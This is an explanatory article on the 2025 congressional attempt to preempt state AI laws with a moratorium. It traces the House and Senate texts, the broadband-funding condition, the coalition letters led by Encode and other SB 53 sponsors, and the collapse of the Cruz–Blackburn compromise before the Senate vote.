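# How Encode and the other SB 53 sponsors fought the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

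## The proposed moratorium and the groups behind SB 53

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The provision, known as the moratorium, was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. It reached the Senate while California's legislature was working on SB 53, which in its final form requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employee whistleblowers. Under the House text, California could still have passed SB 53 but could not have enforced it. Encode, one of three organisations formally backing SB 53, helped lead the national coalition against the provision, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

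### The author and the sponsors

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs the bill and helps negotiate it. SB 53's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 8 hearing, lists the sponsors as Encode, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project.

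Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, and some documents call it Encode Justice or Encode AI. The group had worked with Wiener before on SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to Encode's staff biography *Nathan Calvin*, Calvin led that collaboration while at another advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, before he became Encode's general counsel and vice president of state affairs.

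In a letter that the committee quoted, the three sponsors argued that engineers would "likely be the first to know" that a product endangered the public, but that broad non-disclosure agreements could keep them from telling a government authority. They presented the remedy as modest because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal channels for such reports. The bill had cleared its previous committee by 13 votes to 0, and nobody had filed timely opposition. Five weeks later, it faced a more serious threat from the proposed federal moratorium.

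### The House text

IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the moratorium by 29 votes to 24. The full House passed the bill containing it on May 22 by 215 to 214. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the wording. Section 43201 first gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace its ageing computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) then barred states and their local governments, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any rule "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that were part of interstate commerce.

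The term "automated decision system" covered much more than AI in the ordinary sense. It included any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation meant to influence or replace a human decision.

States could go on enforcing any provision that carried a criminal penalty. They could also enforce a law if:

- its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline permits, procurement and similar procedures so as to speed its adoption;
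- it placed no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax, for instance) unless federal law imposed that requirement, or a generally applicable law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI; and
- any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

Read literally, the "and" before the last item means that a law must meet every condition to be exempt. A generally applicable law is one that applies to everyone and does not single out AI, such as a consumer fraud statute. Frazier and Thierer (2025), a University of Texas legal scholar and an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, defended the idea of a moratorium in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. They treated the conditions as separate exceptions, so that fraud and civil rights statutes would survive. The law professor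 Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found no support for that in the text. Weil was right on a literal reading, because fraud statutes are not written to help AI spread and so fail the opening condition. A court might still have saved such a statute by holding that it does not "regulate" AI, and Frazier and Thierer pointed out that judges often read ambiguous preemption narrowly. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup for *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) that one could reasonably read the exceptions as sparing California's privacy law, but that relying on the courts to agree would be risky.

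Laws written specifically for AI could not avoid the moratorium this way. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote in *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* that the moratorium would almost certainly block laws that imposed duties on AI developers, such as Colorado's 2024 act. SB 53 belonged in the same group. Its April version applied only to companies that had trained a model using at least $100 million of computing power.

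### The Senate's broadband condition

The House bill contained much of President Trump's domestic agenda. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, but the bill moved under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary effect out of reconciliation bills. The Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on whether a provision complies.

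Weil explained why the House text was unlikely to pass. A provision must either change federal spending or revenue in a way that is more than "merely incidental" to some other policy, or be a necessary term or condition of a provision that does. The House had placed its moratorium next to $500 million for the Commerce Department's computers, but the department could probably upgrade them even if Colorado kept enforcing its AI act. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a minimum wage increase, which had a far more direct effect on the federal budget than the moratorium did.

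Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tried to make the moratorium a condition of the spending itself. According to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), his June 5 text added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which offers states about $42.5 billion in grants for internet access. To be eligible, a state had to pause its AI regulations. Unlike a flat ban on all fifty states, a promise made in return for a grant looks like a condition of federal spending. But the first Senate draft was still a free-standing ban, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). The committee revised it and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause".

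On June 21, Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, had cleared the revised provision. Few people on either side had expected her to. Jason Van Beek, a former senior Senate aide, was lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He told Obsolete he was "shocked" for its investigation of the moratorium's origins, *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

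Cruz published the text on June 25 and presented the pause as voluntary: a state that did not want a share of the new $500 million could ignore it. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text held "$42 billion in BEAD funding hostage". The disagreement came down to how three subsections fitted together:

- Subsection (q) contained the pause, and bound any state to which the government obligated (that is, legally committed) BEAD money after enactment.
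- Subsection (p) blocked further BEAD money for states that broke the pause.
- Subsection (g), an existing rule on withdrawing grants, gained a clause that let the Commerce Department "deobligate", or take back, funds awarded to a state not in compliance with (q).

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, noted that the new clause in (g) did not limit the source or date of the funds. A state that accepted any of the $500 million, and later enforced a law that turned out to fall under the pause, could lose its entire BEAD allocation, including money the government had committed years before. Bullock and Arnold also thought that private companies could probably sue to block a state's AI law, as airlines had done under a similarly worded statute, so a lenient Commerce Secretary would have done little to protect states.

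Cantwell went further and argued that the moratorium would apply even to states that refused the new money. Her memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, used Utah as an example. The federal government had committed $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet committed it to the companies that would build its networks. Because subsection (p) also covered money for those companies, and a separate clause required every state to certify compliance, Cantwell concluded that Utah could not spend the $317 million while it enforced its law on disclosing the use of generative AI.

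On June 26, senators disclosed that MacDonough had reopened her review and wanted a rewrite, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). She cleared the provision again a day later. Democrats said in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) that it complied "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million".

The rewrite that followed removed most of the risk for states that wanted no new money. However, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reported that the Commerce Department could still withdraw a state's BEAD money if the state had received any of the new funding and then violated the moratorium. Cruz's office did not deny this, but said that only states taking the extra money ran the risk. By June 30, a compromise had cut the moratorium to five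 years, but the two sides still disagreed about whether a state could refuse the money in practice. Cantwell maintained that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could reject a state's broadband plan until it accepted a share.

Divided evenly among fifty states, the new money came to $10 million each, compared with nearly $850 million each from the original program, so a state that valued its AI laws had good reason to decline. Obsolete argued that smaller and more rural states would find the offer harder to refuse, and might accept without understanding what they had put at risk. Montana's BEAD grant equalled 22 per cent of its state budget, while New York's equalled 0.3 per cent. The House text would have made SB 53 unenforceable outright, whereas under the last Senate drafts California could have kept the bill by turning down the money, provided that Cruz's account of the text held up in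 court and at the Commerce Department.

### The case for a moratorium

The idea for the moratorium seems to have come from Adam Thierer. In the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, published in May 2024, Thierer asked Congress for a "learning period" during which it would block new AI regulators, licensing schemes and open-ended liability, and preempt state rules that interfered with a national market. The pause was meant to give new kinds of AI room to develop, especially at small firms and in open-source projects, and to give policymakers time to find out which problems needed rules. Existing law on civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property would still apply. Thierer complained of a "major bill" on frontier models in California, SB 1047. He took the proposal to a House Energy and Commerce working group in April 2025, about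 six weeks before the committee's vote.

His version was in some ways milder than the one the House passed. Unlike the House text, it would have restrained new federal mandates as well as state ones and left areas of traditional state authority, such as education, insurance and law enforcement, to the states.

By 2025 the supporters' main evidence was the number of AI bills. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 introduced in the first five months of the year, the vast majority in state legislatures. Most bills never become law, and Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, a report sympathetic to the moratorium, put the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100. But supporters worried about the combined burden of many state laws. If New York and Illinois alone passed their pending AI safety bills, Frazier and Thierer wrote, developers would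 face two different sets of reports and regular outside audits, and such costs burden small laboratories and startups most. That argument has some force against a law like Colorado's, which covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it, but much less against SB 53, whose $100 million threshold left startups out.

Supporters of the moratorium cited competition with China as a reason for urgency. Thierer warned that the United States could lose its lead because of red tape, and Cruz's committee titled its fact sheet "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race". Obsolete answered that China already regulated AI far more strictly and had still narrowed the gap, which suggests that regulation doesn't necessarily stop progress, though it may still slow it.

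The large companies had asked for something close to the moratorium. The Trump administration had invited comments on its AI Action Plan earlier in 2025, and Obsolete reviewed the responses. OpenAI wanted preemption together with a "purely voluntary" national framework. Meta wanted preemption of state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda". Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm also known as a16z, wanted a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development". TechNet, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, proposed a moratorium, but only on laws about developing frontier models and only until national standards existed.

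Once the House provision was advancing, several of them supported it or took positions close to it. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta had funded with tens of millions of dollars, announced a seven-figure advertising campaign in support. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, posted in favour of preemption, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that a patchwork of state rules would be "a real mess". A technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision was a "fluke" that had come from Andreessen Horowitz rather than from the biggest companies. That is the account of one anonymous opponent of the moratorium, though Van Beek also named the firm among those pushing for preemption.

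### Whether the patchwork was real

Supporters of the moratorium often described state AI laws as "conflicting", and opponents took the word literally, to mean that one state requires what another forbids, so that no company can obey both. Obsolete found little evidence of such conflicts. The laws differed in definitions, scope and enforcement, but a company operating nationally could generally satisfy all of them by following the strictest. Colorado's AI act and California's privacy law only appeared to conflict. The Colorado act requires employers to keep hiring data as proof that they have not discriminated, while the California law lets people have their data deleted but exempts data that a company must keep under another legal obligation.

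Obsolete's writer publicly asked for examples of contradictory requirements. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. The writer objected that laws can be inconsistent without contradicting each other, and Chilson did not name two laws that a company could not obey at the same time.

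The critics won on the narrow question. But Chilson's figure still describes a real cost, because a firm has to check its products against each definition even if it can meet them all. Many supporters of the moratorium also objected to following the strictest rule everywhere, since that lets California set policy for Texas. Both complaints are arguments for a single national standard, which the moratorium did not contain.

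Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this objection in the New York Times. He sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Without a federal plan, he argued, states would be unable to act and the country would have no national policy to fall back on. Frazier and Thierer's answer was that Congress had preempted state taxes on internet access in 1998 without putting a federal tax in their place, and the internet had flourished. Weil considered that precedent much too narrow to support a ban covering privacy, elections, public safety and children's mental health. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who became one of the moratorium's main advocates in the House, had himself told a technology conference in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

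## The coalition letters of May and June 2025

Between May 15 and June 30, 2025, state officials and advocacy groups sent congressional leaders at least eleven open letters against the moratorium. Most made the same complaint as Obernolte's line about preempting "something with nothing." Encode led three of the letters jointly with other groups, helped to organise a fourth and signed two more.

### Letters to the House

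State Senator Kristen Gonzalez of New York sent one of the earliest letters on May 15, the day after the House committee approved the moratorium. In *Senator Kristen Gonzalez' Joint Elected Letter Opposing the Federal Moratorium*, Gonzalez and other New York officials argued that states were legislating on AI while the federal government struggled to act. More than 50 state legislators backed the letter, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies.

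On May 16, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul and 39 other attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, according to his office's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025). The moratorium would have stopped their own enforcement work. Obsolete reported that they warned the moratorium would nullify laws on AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams.

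The broad civil-society letter of May 19 came from Demand Progress, a progressive group that works on technology policy. Encode only signed it. Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) put the number of signatories at more than 140 organisations, including unions, musicians' groups, environmental groups and organised employees of Google's parent company and Amazon. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) said that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". That claim was too strong, since federal law and state criminal penalties would still have applied.

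They had a better answer to the claim that ordinary law would cover what the moratorium blocked. State regulators often cannot enforce discrimination or injury law against an AI system without knowing how it works, and the moratorium would have blocked many of the laws that could force companies to tell them. Most of the letter dealt with hiring, housing, health care and children, but in one sentence they warned of "large-scale threats", namely cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the production of biological weapons.

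Two days later Encode led 77 advocacy groups in a letter, together with the Young People's Alliance and with Common Sense Media and Fairplay, which both work on children and technology. The groups argued that the provision would leave the industry with "no rules, no accountability, and total control" (Common Sense Media, 2025). They said states would no longer be able to act on sexualised AI companions, social media recommendation algorithms or whistleblower protections. Adam Billen, then Encode's vice president of public policy, said that technology companies had learned to stall bills in Congress and now wanted to disarm the states as well. The House passed the budget bill the next day.

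### The 260 state lawmakers

On June 3, as the bill moved to the Senate, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent Congress a letter asking it to drop the provision. MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among them, so the letter was hard to dismiss as a Democratic complaint. Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, the Democratic minority leader of South Dakota's Senate, led the effort. Guffey was a useful ally in Washington because President Trump had praised him a month earlier for his work on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing sexual images without consent.

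The legislators wrote that they heard from constituents about online harms and could respond faster than Congress. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* quoted their list of laws at risk, which covered consumer transparency, government purchases of AI, patient protection, and artists' rights. The legislators also pointed out that Congress had failed for years to legislate on privacy and social media, so a ban that lasted until Congress acted might last a long time.

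The Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* named the organisers as Mothers Against Media Addiction, Encode, Common Sense Media, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Transparency Coalition itself. In its statement, Encode applauded the letter and credited Guffey and Larson, but did not mention its part in organising it.

### Letters to the Senate

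After Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband grants, its opponents had to argue against a text that kept changing. On June 17 a group of nonprofits delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) named five of the coordinating groups, not including Encode. On June 23 state privacy enforcers objected in a letter, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025) listed the attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont as signatories. The signatories answered the patchwork argument by saying that states regularly build on one another's privacy laws, which keeps the differences smaller than critics suppose.

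Demand Progress wrote again on June 25, this time to the Senate. It reused most of the May text, but added a paragraph in which it called the broadband condition "budgetary blackmail" and a statement that no version of the moratorium would be acceptable. The signatories were nearly the same as in May. The officers of the National Conference of State Legislatures made a similar protest the same day (NCSL, 2025).

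Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Speaker Mike Johnson on June 27 to strip the provision. The signers included the governors of Tennessee, Utah, Montana and Thune's home state of South Dakota. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) noted that many Republican states had passed AI laws of their own. The governors praised the rest of the bill and the president's aim of American dominance in AI, but wrote that they could not support taking away "states' powers to protect our citizens", according to the excerpt in the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*.

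The governors did not mention broadband and described the provision as a ban on all state regulation of AI. By that day, according to Cruz, a state could keep its laws by declining the new money, so their letter was a weak reading of the text. It was still politically awkward for Cruz, because his offer depended on states wanting to accept it.

### The June 27 letter

Encode's second joint letter had the same date and went to the leaders of both parties in both chambers. Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance led it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who opposed the moratorium, published it.

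The groups kept the line about "no rules, no accountability, and total control" and the same three examples from May, but they rewrote what the Senate text had overtaken:

- In May they had said that the provision would wipe out "all" state AI laws. Now they wrote "virtually all", and argued that the exceptions for generally applicable laws and for laws that speed up AI would save only a small fraction.
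- They acknowledged that the latest rewrite tied the moratorium to the new $500 million, but warned, as Bullock and Arnold did, that a state taking any of it still put its original grant at risk.
- They added that the definitions were so vague that a state which had taken the money might avoid legislating on technology in general for ten years, for fear of losing its grant.

One mistake survived from May. The groups still claimed that the provision would stop states from "enacting" AI laws, when it restricted only enforcement.

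Encode's June 28 press release (Encode, 2025) still quoted the letter's May wording, including its reference to the House committee's text. But Encode also explained the broadband risk there and added two arguments: that small states could not afford to defend the lawsuits the provision invited, and that states would start writing a private right to sue into every AI bill. Encode did not explain the second argument, but it presumably meant that the moratorium restrained state enforcers and not private plaintiffs. The companies backing the moratorium would not have wanted more private lawsuits.

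The rest of the letter was about children and federalism. The groups cited a finding that 15 per cent of high school students knew a classmate who had been victimised with AI-generated sexual images. They described AI companions that encouraged self-harm, and called the states "laboratories of democracy". When Blackburn shared the letter, she highlighted the 15 per cent figure.

The signatories had little else in common. The NAACP, the teachers' union AFT and Public Citizen signed, and so did three socially conservative groups, the Institute for Family Studies, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council. Other signatories included the professional arm of the American Psychological Association, a trial lawyers' association, and many small groups that fight human trafficking or advocate for parents. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance and Link Oregon also signed. Both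 worked on internet access, so they had their own stake in the broadband money.

The groups did not mention catastrophic risk or SB 53. They came closest with the phrase "protections for whistleblowers", which were central to that spring's version of SB 53. Encode had signed Demand Progress's warning about biological weapons, but did not repeat it in the letters it led. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and worries mainly about catastrophe, wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that such worries "were not expressed aloud almost at all" during the whole campaign, though he presumed that they had mattered in the background. He did not think this was dishonest, because he held that people opposing a bad bill may point to any of its faults, including those that matter less to them.

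Another letter, dated June 30, the day before the vote, is on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI led more than 130 signatories in opposing the five-year compromise that Cruz had negotiated with Blackburn. They argued that its new exemptions for child safety and artists' rights would fail because a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design. About fifteen groups from the Demand Progress list, including Demand Progress itself, signed this letter after not signing the one of June 27. The Future of Life Institute also signed, but the letter still didn't mention catastrophic risk.

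### How Encode worked

Sneha Revanur described Encode's approach to coalitions in a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Encode began as a network of high school and college volunteers. They could generate calls to Congress, but in her view they seldom achieved political results. Encode then turned to groups with established concerns. She gave the example of mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, and said that Encode let them tell their own stories without "putting words in their mouth". She also thought it wrong to claim to speak for the public, because its views on AI were too varied.

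The letters fit that account. Legislators were the public face of the letter that Encode had helped organise, and the June 27 letter was about the concerns of the child-safety groups that signed it.

Billen, who was Encode's co-executive director by 2026, leads monthly coordination calls that Revanur said reach hundreds of allies. Revanur did not say when the calls began. She spoke of trust built up "over the span of a year", which dates the relationships, but not necessarily the calls, to about the time of the moratorium. Even if the calls had already started, they would have been too infrequent for the last week of June, when the text changed every few days.

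Outside the letters, Encode and Demand Progress also ran a joint campaign with the Tech Oversight Project to track senators' votes and mobilise constituents, according to Demand Progress (2025).

### Agreement on what to oppose

Revanur's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that a coalition this mixed might agree only on what it opposes, and asked whether Encode had to settle for the lowest common denominator. Revanur largely accepted the point for preemption but saw it as an advantage, because people with different goals rally more easily against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. She described two safeguards for other campaigns. Encode keeps firm internal limits on what it will support, and Nathan Calvin, for example, checks partners' child-safety bills for conflicts with free speech. Allies who trust Encode will also get on a call about a disputed line in a bill, and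 often agree to Encode's position.

The limits keep Encode from backing bills it dislikes, and the trust may settle details, but neither gives the allies a shared programme. They did not agree on preemption in general. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said in June that there was "room for a debate" about preempting a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework. ARI could still sign Demand Progress's letter rejecting every version of the moratorium, because none came with a framework.

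In July many of the same groups set out what they wanted in a letter led by Common Sense Media, Encode and Fairplay, among others. It called for audits, testing before and after release, legal liability for harm, stronger privacy law and whistleblower protections. The Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy, which had signed letters on both June 27 and June 30, did not sign this one. Liability and audits may have gone further than they wanted, but the NAACP did not sign it either, so there may be a more ordinary explanation.

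The narrow agreement has been enough to block bills. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported that the coalition "held strong" when Congress tried again later in 2025, still united against a blanket moratorium without a serious federal alternative. Compact's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* made a similar point about the right, arguing that pro-family conservatives had shown they could block the technology industry's allies but would have to work with them to win anything lasting.

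### How many groups there were

Accounts of the campaign put the coalition at 77, 140 or more than 200 members. The 77 groups signed the May 21 letter. The figure of 140 refers to two letters, Demand Progress's of May 19 and Encode's of June 27, and only about a dozen names appear on both. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes "Civil Society (140 organizations)", and the wording shows that these were Demand Progress's signatories.

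TechCrunch's *California’s new AI safety law* gave the largest figure for the coalition's size in October 2025, when it credited Encode with running "a coalition of more than 200 organizations". No single letter that summer had so many signatories. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced a larger letter, but not until November. The two letters with 140 signatories each had roughly 270 different names between them, most of them recruited by Demand Progress or shared with it. But TechCrunch's figure may not depend on Demand Progress's list. The letters of June 27 and June 30 had about 190 different names between them, including a few individuals, and any May signatories who signed neither would bring the total close to 200 or past it.

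So the number is plausible for the letters that Encode led. "Running" the coalition is a more generous description, because Encode shared the lead on every one of those letters. Encode goes further on its website, where it says it "built" the coalition.

### The other two sponsors

Economic Security California Action, the second sponsor of SB 53, took part mainly through its national affiliates. Economic Security Project Action signed both Demand Progress letters and the June 30 letter, but not the June 27 letter. Anna Aurilio of the Economic Security Project spoke for the campaign in Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). She accused Cruz and "his Big Tech pals" of trying to force a decade without regulation on the states, and said that advocates were already calling House Republicans to keep the provision from coming back. This suggests that the campaign involved lobbying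 as well as signing letters, but doesn't show how much of the lobbying her organisation did.

The California group itself signed the July letter, after the vote. In December, it and its national affiliate condemned an executive order against state AI laws, in the Economic Security Project's *Trump’s Executive Order Hands AI’s Future to Big Tech Billionaires* (2025).

Secure AI Project, the third sponsor, did not sign Demand Progress's two letters, the letters of June 27 and June 30, or the July letter. There is no public record of it acting against the moratorium in 2025, though it may have lobbied in private. Its documented campaigning with Encode dates from 2026, when the two groups were promoting AI safety bills in Utah and Tennessee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*.

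## The Cruz–Blackburn compromise and the 99–1 vote

By the last weekend of June the parliamentarian had cleared the moratorium, so its opponents had to remove it on the Senate floor. An amendment to strike it needed only a simple majority. Nearly all of the chamber's 47 Democrats and independents wanted it removed, and if all of them voted to strike it, they needed four Republicans to reach 51 votes. With only three, the vote would tie and the amendment would fail.

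### The Republican opponents

On June 27 The Texas Tribune (2025) named four Republican senators among the moratorium's strongest opponents: Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn was mainly concerned with performers and children. Paul objected to federal overreach, according to The Verge's report on the vote. Hawley, a longtime critic of large technology companies, promised on Steve Bannon's podcast to force a floor vote if nobody removed the provision first. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that dissenting Republicans also raised deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. John Cornyn of Texas worried about his own state's new AI law but did not commit himself.

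The moratorium also faced an obstacle in the House, which had first passed the budget bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and then a close ally of President Trump, admitted on June 3 that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. She called it a violation of states' rights and said she would vote no if the bill came back with the moratorium in it. Adam Thierer, who had proposed the original "learning period", doubted that many Republicans would hold out against the president. He told Nguyen, in the Verge article *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, that many feared a primary challenge if they opposed Trump's priorities.

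Blackburn was the opponent most open to a deal. On June 18 she appeared with Maria Cantwell at an online event against the moratorium. A week later she, Hawley and Paul signed a letter asking Senate Majority Leader John Thune to strip it from the bill. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), she offered Ted Cruz a shorter pause with exemptions that week. When he did not agree, her office announced on June 27 that she would move to strike the provision. She and Cruz reached a deal two days later.

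### What the compromise exempted

The deal, announced on Sunday, June 29, cut the moratorium from ten years to five and rewrote the exemption for generally applicable laws. Blackburn accepted it partly because she thought that Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

The new clause gave examples of generally applicable laws, including those on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The list ended with the common law, the rules judges have built up through their decisions on matters such as negligence. However, the clause described these as laws that may address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to the text Cantwell's staff published in the Senate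 Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

Blackburn particularly wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Governor Bill Lee had signed in March 2024. It protects musicians and other artists against AI imitations of their voice and likeness. Bullock and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis of the new text at 9:55 that evening. They concluded that the ELVIS Act would probably not qualify, for these reasons:

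1. The act belonged to a category on the list, since it protects voice and likeness. But a law on the list was exempt only if it also met the condition about burdens, provided that the condition applied to the whole list.
2. It probably did. A comma separated the condition from "common law", the last item, which suggested that it referred to everything before it. It also made little sense to attach the condition to common law alone, because a general body of law is unlikely to single out AI, whereas a statute like the ELVIS Act can easily do so.
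3. The act would probably fail the condition. It was aimed almost entirely at AI systems and their output, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its effect.

Cantwell's staff reproduced the clause without the comma, which would leave only the argument from common sense, the stronger of the two.

The R Street Institute, where Thierer worked, disagreed in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It maintained that generally applicable laws had always been exempt and that the new list only made this clearer. It expected the opposite problem, that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under another name. But it did not explain what "undue or disproportionate burden" meant if the phrase did not limit the exemption. A better defence was that courts are reluctant to read an exemption in a way that excludes the laws it names. Tennessee could also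 have argued that a law against imitating voices burdens voice imitators no more than its purpose requires. But the exemption would still have protected older publicity laws that were not written with AI in mind, so a court could have given it some effect without saving the ELVIS Act.

At least by Cruz's account, Tennessee would have faced this problem only if it took a share of the $500 million. If it did, an AI company could probably have sued to stop the state from enforcing the act, and Tennessee would have had to litigate a phrase with no settled meaning. R Street itself conceded that "many challenging questions" remained about enforcement.

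The compromise was harsher than the earlier draft in one respect. The draft had exempted generally applicable laws regardless of how heavily they fell on AI, but the compromise added a test of that burden. Bullock and Arnold thought facial recognition and data protection laws might lose their exemption as a result, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, warned that even long-standing common law could become unenforceable against AI.

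Some of the other criticism was overstated. Cantwell said that states, school districts and parents would have to prove that a law was not an undue burden, and Encode and its partners said the same of states. The clause did not assign the burden of proof to anyone. Cantwell's staff also listed criminal laws against non-consensual intimate images among those at risk, although elsewhere in the same document they treated laws with criminal penalties as safe.

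### Monday, June 30

The Senate began voting on amendments at about 9:30 on Monday morning, according to The Washington Times (2025). Cruz appeared to have the votes, since with Blackburn's support he could lose Hawley and Paul and still win.

By then advocacy groups had the legal analysis, and they took it to Senate leaders during the day, Transformer reported. ARI warned that the moratorium would still cover "even the ELVIS Act". Encode, ARI and their partners sent their joint letter against the compromise. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition of more than 240 national organisations, told senators it would count a vote for the compromise against them in its ratings.

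Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cantwell's staff collected supporting statements from about twenty organisations in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. They quoted Bullock and Arnold at length, along with the letter that Encode had co-led. Songwriters of North America rejected the compromise, although it was supposed to protect people like the group's members. Common Sense Media said that the senators had written the child-safety language without its input. The staff also included a remark by Trump supporters Steve Bannon and Mike Davis about a "semi-truck sized" loophole.

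Bannon, a former Trump adviser, hosts the podcast *War Room*. Davis runs the Article III Project, a conservative legal group. In the account they gave Nguyen, Davis called Bannon at 8 a.m. and asked for the first hour of that day's show. Bannon had assumed the question was settled because Blackburn had agreed to the deal. Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original", and they spent the hour urging listeners to call their senators. Bannon said he then spoke to Blackburn, promised her his audience's support and told her she did not have to compromise.

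At about 2 p.m. a lobbyist with Republican connections told Nguyen that Blackburn seemed to be preparing an amendment to strike the moratorium. Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his show that she had abandoned the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she had not. At about 8 p.m. Blackburn confirmed that she had abandoned it. In a statement published by Axios, she called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she and Cantwell filed their own amendment, which consisted of a single instruction, "Strike section 40012."

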